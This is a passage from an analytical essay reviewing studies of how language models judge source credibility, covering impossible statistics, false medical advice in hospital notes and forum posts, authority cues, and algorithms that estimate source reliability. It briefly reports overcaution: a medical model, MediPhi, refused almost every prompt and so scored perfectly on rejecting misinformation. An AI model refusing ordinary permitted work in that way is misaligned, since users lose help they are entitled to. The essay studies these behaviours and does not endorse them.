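Pradhan and Goley tried three extra instructions. The first, a general request to evaluate the sources critically, changed the index for impossible statistics by at most 0.08. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, with an instruction to give less weight to sources that failed. Each cell below gives the index with impossible statistics, then the index with valid ones.

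| Model | No extra instruction | Verify consistency | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

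The researchers conclude that the instructions produced blanket scepticism, because models that lowered their trust in impossible statistics generally lowered it in valid ones too. That describes Sonnet and OLMo well under the second instruction. Opus was more selective, as its trust fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones.

This conclusion also understates how much the checklist helped. With it, each of the six models' indices differed by 0.11 to 0.28 between valid and impossible statistics, compared with at most 0.10 without it. The checklist still had serious drawbacks, since Sonnet lost much of its trust in valid evidence, while Qwen and OLMo became more trusting of both kinds. Developers also can't normally write a checklist for flaws nobody has found yet.

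### What the models represent internally

Qwen and OLMo are open models, so the researchers could examine their internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used probes, which are simple formulas that predict from this activity which of two kinds of message the model was given. They trained each probe on one topic, such as retention, and tested it on another, such as advertising. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

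Probes for telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, but probes for telling valid statistics from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read only the analyst's message, the scores for statistics were 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that the other messages in the thread suppress a validity signal that the models otherwise have.

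The evidence for suppression is weaker than these averages suggest. For the isolated messages, the researchers counted a consistently wrong probe as a success because its answers still separated the two kinds. With ordinary scoring, the averages would be about 0.40 and 0.46. The separation is real, but it ran in opposite directions for different topics, so it isn't a single signal for "these numbers are impossible".

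A general signal of that kind may not exist, because a narrow interval and a high correlation are wrong for different reasons. Within the retention thread, a probe separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly in OLMo (0.995), so the model's internal activity did distinguish the two, even though the probe didn't carry over to other topics.

Pradhan and Goley also scrambled the internal representation of the analyst's message and restored it one layer at a time, to see which parts affected the estimate. In Qwen, valid and impossible statistics affected the estimate in nearly the same way. This test gives better evidence than the probes do that the method description influences the answer. But they bypassed the model's written reasoning for this test, and they couldn't run it on the Claude models or GPT-5.4.

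### Vigilance towards the source and the content

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people can rely on communication only because they have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. Some of these mechanisms assess whether the speaker is competent and honest (vigilance towards the source), and others assess whether the message is believable whoever sent it (vigilance towards the content). A logical proof deserves belief and a contradiction does not, regardless of how trustworthy the speaker is.

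Checking each message against everything one knows would take too long. Sperber and colleagues therefore suggest that listeners check it against the background knowledge they have already recalled to understand it. Suppose you believe Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know medical training takes years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil.

The impossible interval is a contradiction in content, but a reader can miss it by understanding both "2,400 accounts" and "74.97% to 75.03%" without recalling the formula that connects them. If this explanation is right, many people would probably miss it too. Pradhan and Goley didn't test people on the same threads, so their experiment can't show that models are worse than people. They do cite a 2012 experiment in which meaningless equations made non-experts rate research more highly.

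If AI assistants don't check figures, that could also affect what people write. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because hearers are on guard against being misled. If many people read research only through assistants that give more weight to precise-looking figures without checking them, authors have less reason to get those figures right.

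### Argument or credential

A reader can use a method description as argument content or as a credential. The analyst's statement that they have records for 2,400 accounts is testimony, but the claim that 2,400 accounts allow a margin of error of about two points is argument, because anyone who knows the formula can check it. A reader who treats the description as argument must be willing to count it against the analyst when the figures don't fit. If the description makes the reader trust the analyst more whatever the figures are, the reader is using it as a credential, as can happen with a clinical style in medical text.

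*Trust, but Don't Verify* suggests that the models used the statistics mainly as a credential in the disease thread. In the retention thread, the stronger models used them partly as argument, since the analyst lost the benefit of valid statistics when the interval was impossible. The weak effect of the unsuitable method also shows that the models responded to more than technical vocabulary. They may have recognised that the method didn't suit the question, or only that its description was less like those in good research.

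It can be reasonable to treat a method description as a credential. An analyst who invents 18 months of company data risks being found out by colleagues, so the description is some evidence of real work. Someone who posts an anonymous web page runs much less of that risk, and a methods section is now as easy to generate as a set of rebuttals. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that readers should treat references in AI answers as more content to check, because a fabricated reference looks just like a real one. An assistant should treat the methods sections it reads the same way.

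The experiment also varied more familiar signs of reputation and bias, with very little effect. Presenting the partner as senior didn't change the average index, and disclosing conflicts of interest changed it by 0.02. But these cues were subtle. One conflict was disclosed in a remark that the same bank analyst had priced the company's earlier funding round. Real outlet and shop names strongly affected models in other experiments, so this result is weak evidence that reputation doesn't matter to them.

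### Being able to check and checking

The earlier calculation of what a check is worth assumed that the reader runs it. Other experiments show why a model might not.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small models word problems with an unsupported premise added to the question. One problem gave no prices. When asked for the total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that it had no financial information. When the question instead said that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered $42 without mentioning that the price wasn't in the problem. Across the models, a usable premise made them flag the missing information less often, by 8 to 30 percentage points.

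Answering $42 isn't necessarily a mistake, since, as Madiraju points out, a user may supply a premise and expect the model to work from it. In a second test, Gemma-4-E2B flagged a wrong intermediate value in a worked solution only 34% of the time. That is harder to excuse, because the model could have checked the value against the problem. A model could use an impossible interval in the same way, as a ready-made reason to prefer one source.

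Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, identify a more specific weakness. Seven models experimented on simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and a hidden fault, then had to name the fault and repair the organism. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 medium-difficulty organisms but named the right fault in only 55% of them. When experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

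The researchers then gave all seven models the same records of experiments, along with two possible faults and the result each fault would produce in every experiment. The models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, this fell to between 51% and 74%, so finding the decisive result in a long record was not the main difficulty.

The retention thread requires a similar step. To detect that the reported interval is wrong, a model has to calculate the interval that 2,400 accounts would produce. A request for a statistical review prompts that calculation in a way that a request for a retention estimate doesn't. This is only a possible explanation, because Gogleva and colleagues didn't test reported statistics.

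### Whether newer models would do better

All six models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Opus 4.5 already discounted the impossible interval, and it responded fairly selectively to a simple instruction to check. This gives some reason to expect that a model with more skill and more time to reason would catch that flaw more often.

But training may improve a model's checking of statistics more slowly than its other skills. The researchers compared versions of OLMo from successive stages of its training as an assistant. Between the first and last stages, the difference in influence between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. The last stages rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, which may teach a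 model to reason well from the numbers it is given but not to check them.

Results from newer models are mixed. GPT-6 Sol, which followed sources' track records perfectly in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, hardly responded to the quality of the evidence. Its choices changed by only 5 percentage points when a record left out part of the identifier for the thing in question. But when the researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B an explicit rule for weighing evidence, the effect of swapping two sources' track records rose from about 25 points to 64. The same rule did not increase the effect in the 9B version. Newer models can therefore respond well to a clear rule, but this experiment didn't include impossible statistics.

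Newer models will probably catch the flaw in the retention interval more often. It is less clear that they will catch flaws like the one in the disease correlation, because that takes specialist knowledge as well as arithmetic.

A developer could also have an assistant review each source's figures separately before comparing the sources. The review would need specific questions, because all six models criticised every valid claim when asked only to look for problems. Suppose the unknown author's page about the houseplant reports no toxin in 30 leaves and concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than one leaf in 1,000 contains it. Thirty clean leaves support a limit of only about one in ten. A limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean leaves. An assistant that checks what 30 leaves can show would find the mistake however professional the page looks. It could then count the 30 leaves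 as modest evidence that the plant is safe, but trust the author's other calculations less.

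## False medical advice in hospital notes and social media posts

Hospital notes also have a recognisable style, and readers have better reasons to trust it than a stranger's statistics, because clinicians write notes for colleagues who will act on them. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Lancet Digital Health* whether models accept false medical advice more readily in hospital notes than in social media posts.

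The researchers ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models. Their press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions only nine models and over a million prompts, and some news reports repeat part of this. The journal's comment on the paper, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted as *Large language models and misinformation*, gives the larger figures.

### Notes, myths and invented cases

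The researchers started with real discharge notes, which summarise a hospital stay and list the patient's next steps. Two physicians added one false recommendation to each note. One was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe it. For the social media material, physicians chose 140 health myths from more than 760 forum posts. The third set was 300 short invented cases that physicians had checked for realism.

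*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a neutral prompt that asked the model to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information. Ten other versions presented the same content with a named fallacy, such as circular reasoning or an appeal to emotion, popularity or authority. The researchers recorded whether the model accepted the false claim and whether it recognised the fallacy.

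Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with the neutral prompt, the models accepted the false advice 46.1% of the time in discharge notes and 8.9% of the time in social media posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports an overall rate of about 32%. That rate depends heavily on the mix of material. If the models accepted the invented cases about as rarely as the myths in social media posts, discharge notes must have made up roughly 60% of the prompts, and a smaller share would have lowered the overall rate.

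### The claims differed as well as the style

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that what matters to these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written." The gap between notes and posts can't establish this, because the two sets contained different claims. The false advice in the notes included avoiding citrus before laboratory tests and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The myths in the posts included medical uses for rectal garlic and the idea that certain foods are equivalent to prescription blood thinners.

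Some real tests require patients to avoid certain foods, so the citrus advice is much closer to the truth than the garlic advice. Popular myths also attract public corrections, which may be in a model's training data, but there are no published corrections of advice newly invented by two physicians. The models might therefore have accepted more of the notes' claims than the posts' even if every claim had appeared in the same plain list. The false advice in a note also appears among genuine recommendations, where a careless reader could miss it without trusting notes any more than posts.

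To separate these explanations, researchers could put every claim in both settings, with the garlic advice in a discharge note and the citrus advice in a forum post. If acceptance depended on the setting, the clinical form would be serving as a credential. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* says the study documents this effect, which it calls "clinical language shielding". This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it.

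*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot that kept the wording of the claim fixed, reports that AI agents revised their conclusions in 77% to 89% of cases when a false finding arrived as prose attributed to a person. When the same finding arrived as the output of a software tool, they did so in 8% to 83% of cases. But the conditions differed in both the named source and the format, so either could explain the gap.

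### Most fallacies made the models more suspicious

The fallacy versions give clearer evidence than the comparison of notes with posts because they changed the framing but kept the claim the same. Most of them lowered acceptance or left it about the same. Saying that many people supported the statement had the largest effect, reducing acceptance to about one in eight.

Two framings raised acceptance of the false advice overall: a slippery slope, which warned that ignoring the statement could have serious medical consequences, and an appeal to authority, such as "A senior clinician with extensive experience confirms the following statement". The appeal to authority raised acceptance in the notes and the invented cases, but made no material difference to acceptance of the social media myths. A sensible reader would behave in roughly the same way, deferring to a senior clinician on unfamiliar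 advice but not on a claim the reader already knows to be false.

The effect of popularity is harder to interpret. Widespread belief in a health claim isn't a reason to think it false, but people often say that a claim is widely believed when they pass on myths, so this wording may have made the models suspicious. The experiment can't show whether this suspicion was well judged because, as HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* notes, every prompt contained misinformation. A model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted 0% of the false claims because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

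Larger models generally accepted fewer of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4b-it accepted over 60%. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, though size may explain part of the difference.

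### Changing who makes the claim

Later tests on models from 2026 vary the source more directly. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false sentence to multiple-choice medical questions and measured how often it turned a model's right answer into a wrong one. The sentence either had no source, reported what a patient believed, or cited an authority such as a guideline or discharge note. The commercial models below used the higher of the reasoning settings tested.

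| Right answers lost after a false claim | No source | Patient | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.1% | 6.0% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.2% | 12.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6% | 13.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73.1% | 23.2% | 80.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 75.4% | 38.0% | 80.9% |
| Average of all 11 configurations | 65.2% | 18.5% | 69.5% |

Citing an authority increased a claim's effect by only about four percentage points on average compared with giving no source, and reduced it for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The large difference was between claims attributed to patients and all other claims. The models seem to have treated an unattributed medical statement almost as if it came from a guideline, and discounted a statement only when it named a doubtful source.

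The difference could again have come from the claims themselves, so Zhou and colleagues reassigned the sources on a subset of 600 questions, keeping the question, the wrong answer and the type of falsehood the same. The patient's claims were still by far the least persuasive to all three models they tested.

Some of the switches to a wrong answer may have been defensible, because clinicians who reviewed 89 of the added claims judged only 65 clearly false. More reasoning didn't reliably help. It lowered GPT-5.4's loss of right answers from 39.6% to 36.1% but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 37.5% to 54.0%. MedGemma, which has extra medical training, did slightly worse than the similarly sized Gemma 4, though Gemma 4 is a newer model.

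*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) took 8,627 of the same questions and replaced the false medical claim with a statement such as "The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B". GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer it was given 49% of the time, compared with 21% after the false medical claim and 5% when nothing was added. The rate rose by 71 percentage points when the statement was attributed to a guideline or similar authority, 53 when it had no attribution and only 4 when it was attributed to a patient.

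An answer without reasons persuades a model more than a false reason does, perhaps because the model can check the reason, while "The correct answer is D", printed below an exam question, looks like part of an answer key. Tests in this format may therefore exaggerate how much models would trust a bare assertion in a real medical record.

AI models are much more likely to accept a clinician's answer when it comes with an explanation. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o that a clinician disagreed with its wrong answer, and gave it the clinician's answer, which was correct. GPT-4o corrected 58% of its errors when a medical student gave a valid explanation, compared with 36% when a specialist gave no explanation and 90% when a specialist gave a valid one. However, models could not reliably tell good explanations from bad ones,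 and fabricated explanations led them to change about 30% of their right answers to wrong ones.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) varied only the title of the person endorsing an answer. Unaided, a small DeepSeek model correctly answered 54% of one set of medical exam questions. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did. It rose by 38 points when the physician endorsed the right answer. Deferring to a physician is reasonable for a model that gets nearly half the questions wrong, since a real physician would usually be right.

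The models' treatment of juniors is harder to defend. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell by 4.2 points and GPT-4o's by 3.2 when a medical student gave the right answer. A student who does better than guessing provides at least weak evidence for their answer, so a right answer should never make the model less accurate. The drops amount to only 13 and 10 questions out of 308, so chance may account for some of them.

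### When to believe the note

Clinical notes contain mistakes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients who had read their own visit notes. One in five reported a mistake, and 40% of those considered it serious. *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* compared 90 summaries with the patients' charts and found inaccurate medication details in about a third. But these figures count notes with at least one mistake, and a note contains many statements, so any single statement is much more likely to be right than a whole note is to be free of mistakes.

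This justifies some of the extra trust. Suppose that one in 200 recommendations in hospital notes is wrong, compared with half of those on a health forum. Suppose also that a model's medical knowledge makes it doubt 90% of wrong recommendations and 5% of sound ones. When it doubts a forum post, the probability that the advice is wrong is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

When it has the same doubt about a note, the probability is

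0.005 × 0.9 / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.08

By Hume's rule, the model's doubt justifies rejecting the post but only querying the note. The model should trust its medical knowledge over the note when it would almost never have such a doubt about sound advice. With these numbers, the note is more likely wrong than right if the model would doubt fewer than about one in 220 sound recommendations.

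Omar and colleagues, however, told the models in their neutral prompt to look for false information, which should have made them more suspicious than usual. If a model expected one in ten recommendations to be wrong, the same doubt would raise the probability that a recommendation was wrong to 0.67. The usual reliability of ordinary notes therefore does little to justify accepting almost half of the false advice.

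A note also deserves more trust about the patient than about medicine in general. An assistant should usually believe a note's report of an operation or a test result, because the clinician had access to the patient and the assistant didn't. The assistant can check a general claim, such as that cold milk helps a bleeding oesophagus, against guidelines. Even then, an unusual recommendation may have a reason that the note leaves out, such as kidney disease that calls for a lower dose. The assistant should therefore tell the user what the note recommends, explain how this conflicts with standard advice and suggest asking the clinic before following the note.

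Letting a model check claims helps more than giving it a general warning. When Zhou and colleagues warned three models that the added context might be false, the share of correct answers they lost fell by 10 to 14 points. On a set of 93 especially hard questions, web search reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses from 81.5% to 16.1%, though each figure rests on only about 30 answers.

Notes may also become less reliable as models write more of them. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had one model add an unconfirmed diagnosis to hospital records and another summarise them. The added diagnosis reappeared in 25% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16% when it was one that rarely does. Summaries that included it almost always described it as only a possibility, and standard quality scores didn't detect the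 problem. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged that the record didn't support the added diagnosis in 14. Seven of those diagnoses reached the summary, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Hospitals could reduce this risk by marking the passages a model wrote, so that later readers, human or AI, don't trust them as much as notes written by clinicians.

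## Estimating a source's record from its past answers

A mark on a hospital note can show that a model wrote a passage, but not how often that model is right. The odds calculation for two sources that disagree requires that rate. Some systems try to estimate it by comparing a source's past answers with those of other sources, instead of relying on the source's name.

### Scoring websites by their facts

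Google's PageRank gives a page a high score when many well-linked pages link to it, which captures popularity better than accuracy. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from a team at Google, proposes scoring sites by the facts they state. It defines a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct, so stating few facts does not lower a site's score.

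Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion three-part statements from the web, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The algorithm first assumed that every source was 80% accurate. It then estimated which statements were true, used those estimates to rescore the sources, and repeated the two steps. It also estimated how reliable the extraction programs were, because they misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong.

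In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. Suppose each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers. Each page then multiplies the odds of its answer, compared with any other, by

0.6 / (0.4 / 10) = 15

The two extra pages for "American" make it 225 times as likely as "Kenyan" and bring its probability to 0.995. This calculation applies the lottery objection to Hume, since careless mistakes would seldom produce the same wrong answer. But "Kenyan" was a popular rumour, and mistakes on pages that repeat a rumour aren't random.

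The scores covered 119 million pages and differed sharply from PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers manually examined 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Twelve of the 100 scored high largely because of trivial facts, as when a site about Hindi films repeatedly states that a film is in Hindi.

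### Cross-checking the sources an assistant searches

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, applied a similar idea to assistants that search for documents. Their method has five steps:

1. Write questions that the documents should answer, such as "What causes COVID-19?", and have a language model answer each one separately from each source. If a source has nothing relevant, or the model's answer doesn't match the source's documents, record "I don't know".
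2. Group answers that mean the same thing, give every source one vote, and treat the winning answer as provisionally right.
3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the winners, ignoring "I don't know".
4. Turn each score w into a voting weight of Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and vote again. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the weights settle.
5. When a user asks something, go down the list from the most reliable source, keep the first four that have an answer, and take their weighted vote.

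The formula in step 4 gives zero weight to a source that guesses among N equally likely answers, because guessing would score 1/N. A source that scores lower gets a negative weight.

Suppose four sources answer five questions. In the table, "a" is always the true answer, though this isn't part of the algorithm's input, and a dash means "I don't know". The last two columns give each source's score and, in brackets, its new weight.

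| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | a | a | a | a | 0.8 (2.2) | 1.0 (3.0) |
| B | a | a | a | – | – | 1.0 (3.0) | 1.0 (3.0) |
| C | b | b | b | a | b | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.2 (−0.2) |
| D | a | c | c | b | b | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.2 (−0.2) |

In round 1, every vote counts equally. The true answer wins the first four questions, but C and D happen to make the same mistake on the fifth and outvote A. A therefore wrongly loses a point, and C and D each wrongly gain one. In round 2, A's weight of 2.2 exceeds C and D's combined 1.2, so the fifth answer changes to "a". The new scores are the true ones, and a third round changes nothing.

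Hwang and colleagues tested the method on invented sources. In the hardest version, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time and had documents for about 60% of the questions. The algorithm estimated reliability from 200 questions and then answered 1,400 others. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on a standard set of factual questions:

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | Estimated weights | True weights |
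|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Weighting helps a lot when most sources are bad, but not when nearly all are good. The estimated weights worked about as well as the true ones. With 1,000 sources and GPT-4o mini, checking relevance in step 5 raised accuracy from 68.9% to 76.8%, because it selected the four most reliable sources that had an answer instead of the four most reliable overall.

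The algorithm could recognise two good sources among seven bad ones because each bad source picked its wrong answer at random from nine possibilities. On an average question, the true answer got about 1.5 votes and each wrong answer only about 0.4. If the bad sources had all shared one wrong answer, it would have got about 3.8 votes, and the algorithm would have scored them as the reliable sources.

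The researchers also tried real sources, asking GPT-4o mini to check claims against Google News. They estimated that 17.5% of one politician's fact-checked claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For a second politician, they estimated 53.9%, and PolitiFact's figure was 60.6%. For an account that posts breaking news, they estimated 66.0%, and their own checks gave 73.8%. These are good estimates, but the news search may have returned articles that reported PolitiFact's verdicts, which would make the agreement less impressive.

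### When two sources copy the same errors

Now suppose that C and D both take their answers from one list, which is right about the first three questions and wrong about the last two. A and B answer as before.

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | True accuracy | Score after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | a | a | a | a | 100% | 0.6 (1.4) |
| B | a | a | a | – | – | 100% | 1.0 (3.0) |
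| C | a | a | a | b | b | 60% | 1.0 (3.0) |
| D | a | a | a | b | b | 60% | 1.0 (3.0) |

C and D outvote A on the last two questions and get perfect scores. In round 2 their lead over A grows from 2 votes against 1 to 6.0 against 1.4. A ends up with the lowest score even though it is the only source that got all five questions right. If A and B later agree against C and D on a new question, an equal vote would be a tie, but the weighted vote goes to C and D by 6.0 to 4.4.

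Shared mistakes are normally a good sign of copying, but the algorithm can't detect them here because it has classed the copied mistakes as correct answers. Counting C and D as one source would leave A's answer tied with theirs, and the five rows of answers justify little more than a tie.

The same thing happens with real AI systems. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 agents on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Six were variants of Llama 3.2 that got 43% to 49% right, and four were variants of Qwen 2.5 that got 76% to 83%. The Dawid–Skene method, a classic way to estimate reliability from agreement, ranked the Llama group first. The answers the method chose were right 50% of the time, compared with 62% for a simple majority vote. The same method beat the majority vote on simulated agents with independent errors, so shared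 errors caused the failure.

Treating agents with the same base model as roughly one voter raised accuracy to 72%. This discounting fails when the largest group is also the best. After Berti-Equille added ten near-copies of the strongest agent, the majority vote reached 81%, while the discounted vote stayed at 71% to 72%. She tried two statistics for telling which situation applied without an answer key, but neither worked. Choosing the agent that scored best on 20 questions with known answers worked much better, giving about 81% accuracy on the original pool.

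This problem may grow as AI systems write more of what other systems read. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Two web pages written by different models can therefore share an error even if neither copied the other.

### Later systems

Hwang and colleagues' scores stay fixed until someone recalculates them, so a hacked account could spread falsehoods while keeping the score it earned earlier. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates its scores after every question. *CrEst* (2025) estimates the credibility of individual documents from how closely they agree with one another in meaning. It needs no human labels, but copies of the same document also agree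 closely.

Other systems estimate reliability without computing a record. The system in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a page's relevance by a prior estimate of its source's reliability, which is closer to a reputation. *ReliableRAG* (2026) has a language model rate each document's credibility from 0 to 10. This requires no other sources, but the ratings depend on the answers the rating model would already tend to give. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, among sources that are wrong equally often, the most harmful is the one whose errors match the model's own likely errors. A model is also likely to miss those errors when rating documents.

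### Training models to use a record

A reliability score is useful only if the model that writes the answer uses it. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a high, medium or low credibility label before each document and found that models of the time made little use of the labels. Llama 2 7B fell from 31% to 18% on one set of multi-step questions when given the labels.

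To teach models to use labels on their sources, researchers labelled documents by how well they matched a question and had GPT-3.5 write explanations of the correct answers that took the labels into account. They then fine-tuned three models on about 15,000 examples. In a test where three-quarters of the news articles were fake, and every fake carried a low label, the fine-tuned Mistral 7B answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 32% for the standard Mistral assistant given the same labels. The training had used labels for relevance only, so the model had learned to follow labels in general. Its accuracy therefore depends on whoever assigns them. On one difficult set of questions, replacing automatic labels with perfect ones raised a trained model's accuracy from 34% to 63%.

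Models from 2026 can still misjudge a stated record. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved substantially towards a predictor's choice after being told that the predictor was right 25% of the time on four-option questions, which is no better than chance. They did so even when told that it was right 0% of the time, which should have ruled its choice out.

Giving a model the past answers themselves doesn't ensure that it uses them either. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models on problems with advice from two peers, one of which had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other wrong in all five. At test time they swapped the roles, so that the peer with the bad record was right. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on maths problems fell only from 86.5%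 to 81.1%. By itself, this result could reflect good judgement of the peers' reasoning, which the model could see. But when both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%, below the 64.9% it reached when trained to work alone.

To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues had the model write a profile of each peer from the history before it saw the new question. Without further training, this raised the model's accuracy on programming problems from 50% to 76% when the peers gave only their answers.

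A model might also learn which sources to trust while it learns facts in training. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using made-up aliases for famous people. Statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra" came with one of two tags, each a random string of letters. In the first stage of training, statements with one tag always matched a set of questions and answers about the aliases, and statements with the other never did. In the second stage, the model saw new statements with both tags but no questions to confirm or refute them. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their statements had the tag that had been reliable in the first stage.

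The effect was small but consistent, and stronger in larger models. When the researchers made the good tag right only 95% of the time, the model learned false statements with the good tag better than true statements with the bad one. It relied on the tag over the evidence in its training data, much as a reader can rely on an author's name over the argument. For reasons that remain unexplained, on a test that asked for the person behind an alias, the model learned statements with a tag it had never seen before better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers also warned that a model could come to treat a conspiracy theory as reliable if enough other text seemed to support it.

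*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as the model inferring a source's reliability from scattered training data. Ordinary training gives models little opportunity to do this. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers usually train models on text without information about where it came from, so models have mainly style to go by. Adding web addresses to the training text might help, but so far researchers have done this only in small models. Current models may have learned to rely on the wrong signal, since Ashkinaze and colleagues found them more sensitive to a source's popularity than to its reliability.

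### Whether a computed record satisfies the reductionist

Local reductionists think we need positive reasons to trust a particular source, and a score based on the source's past answers seems to be one. It is a better reason than fame because it can go down when the source gets things wrong. But the systems check a source's statements mostly against other people's statements, so the score itself depends on testimony and the circularity objection still applies.

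Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. Two sources that guess at random among ten answers will agree 10% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time, either they both tend to be right or their answers have a common origin. The algorithms assume that they tend to be right. Berti-Equille's failed search for a warning sign suggests that the answers alone often can't show which explanation is correct.

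Outside checks can improve estimates of a source's accuracy. Dong and colleagues roughly halved their error when they set the starting scores using Freebase, a large public database of facts, instead of giving every source 80%. They also used Freebase to grade the results, which probably overstates the improvement. A strict reductionist would object that a database and an exam's answer key are testimony too, and would accept only first-hand checks, such as running a program. A few such checks can be enough if the sources differ greatly. Twenty checks estimate a hit rate of about 70% only to within 20 percentage points either way, but that is enough to tell Berti-Equille's best agent from her worst.

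A new source has no record to check. Dong and colleagues' programs found only one fact on each of more than a billion pages. They merged such pages with others from the same site, so a new page takes on the site's score. This is sensible, but it again relies on inherited reputation. A generous default score would let the owner of a site that has sunk to 30% move to a new address and start again at 80%. Laplace's more cautious rule starts an unknown source at 50% and raises it to 80% after three right answers out of three.

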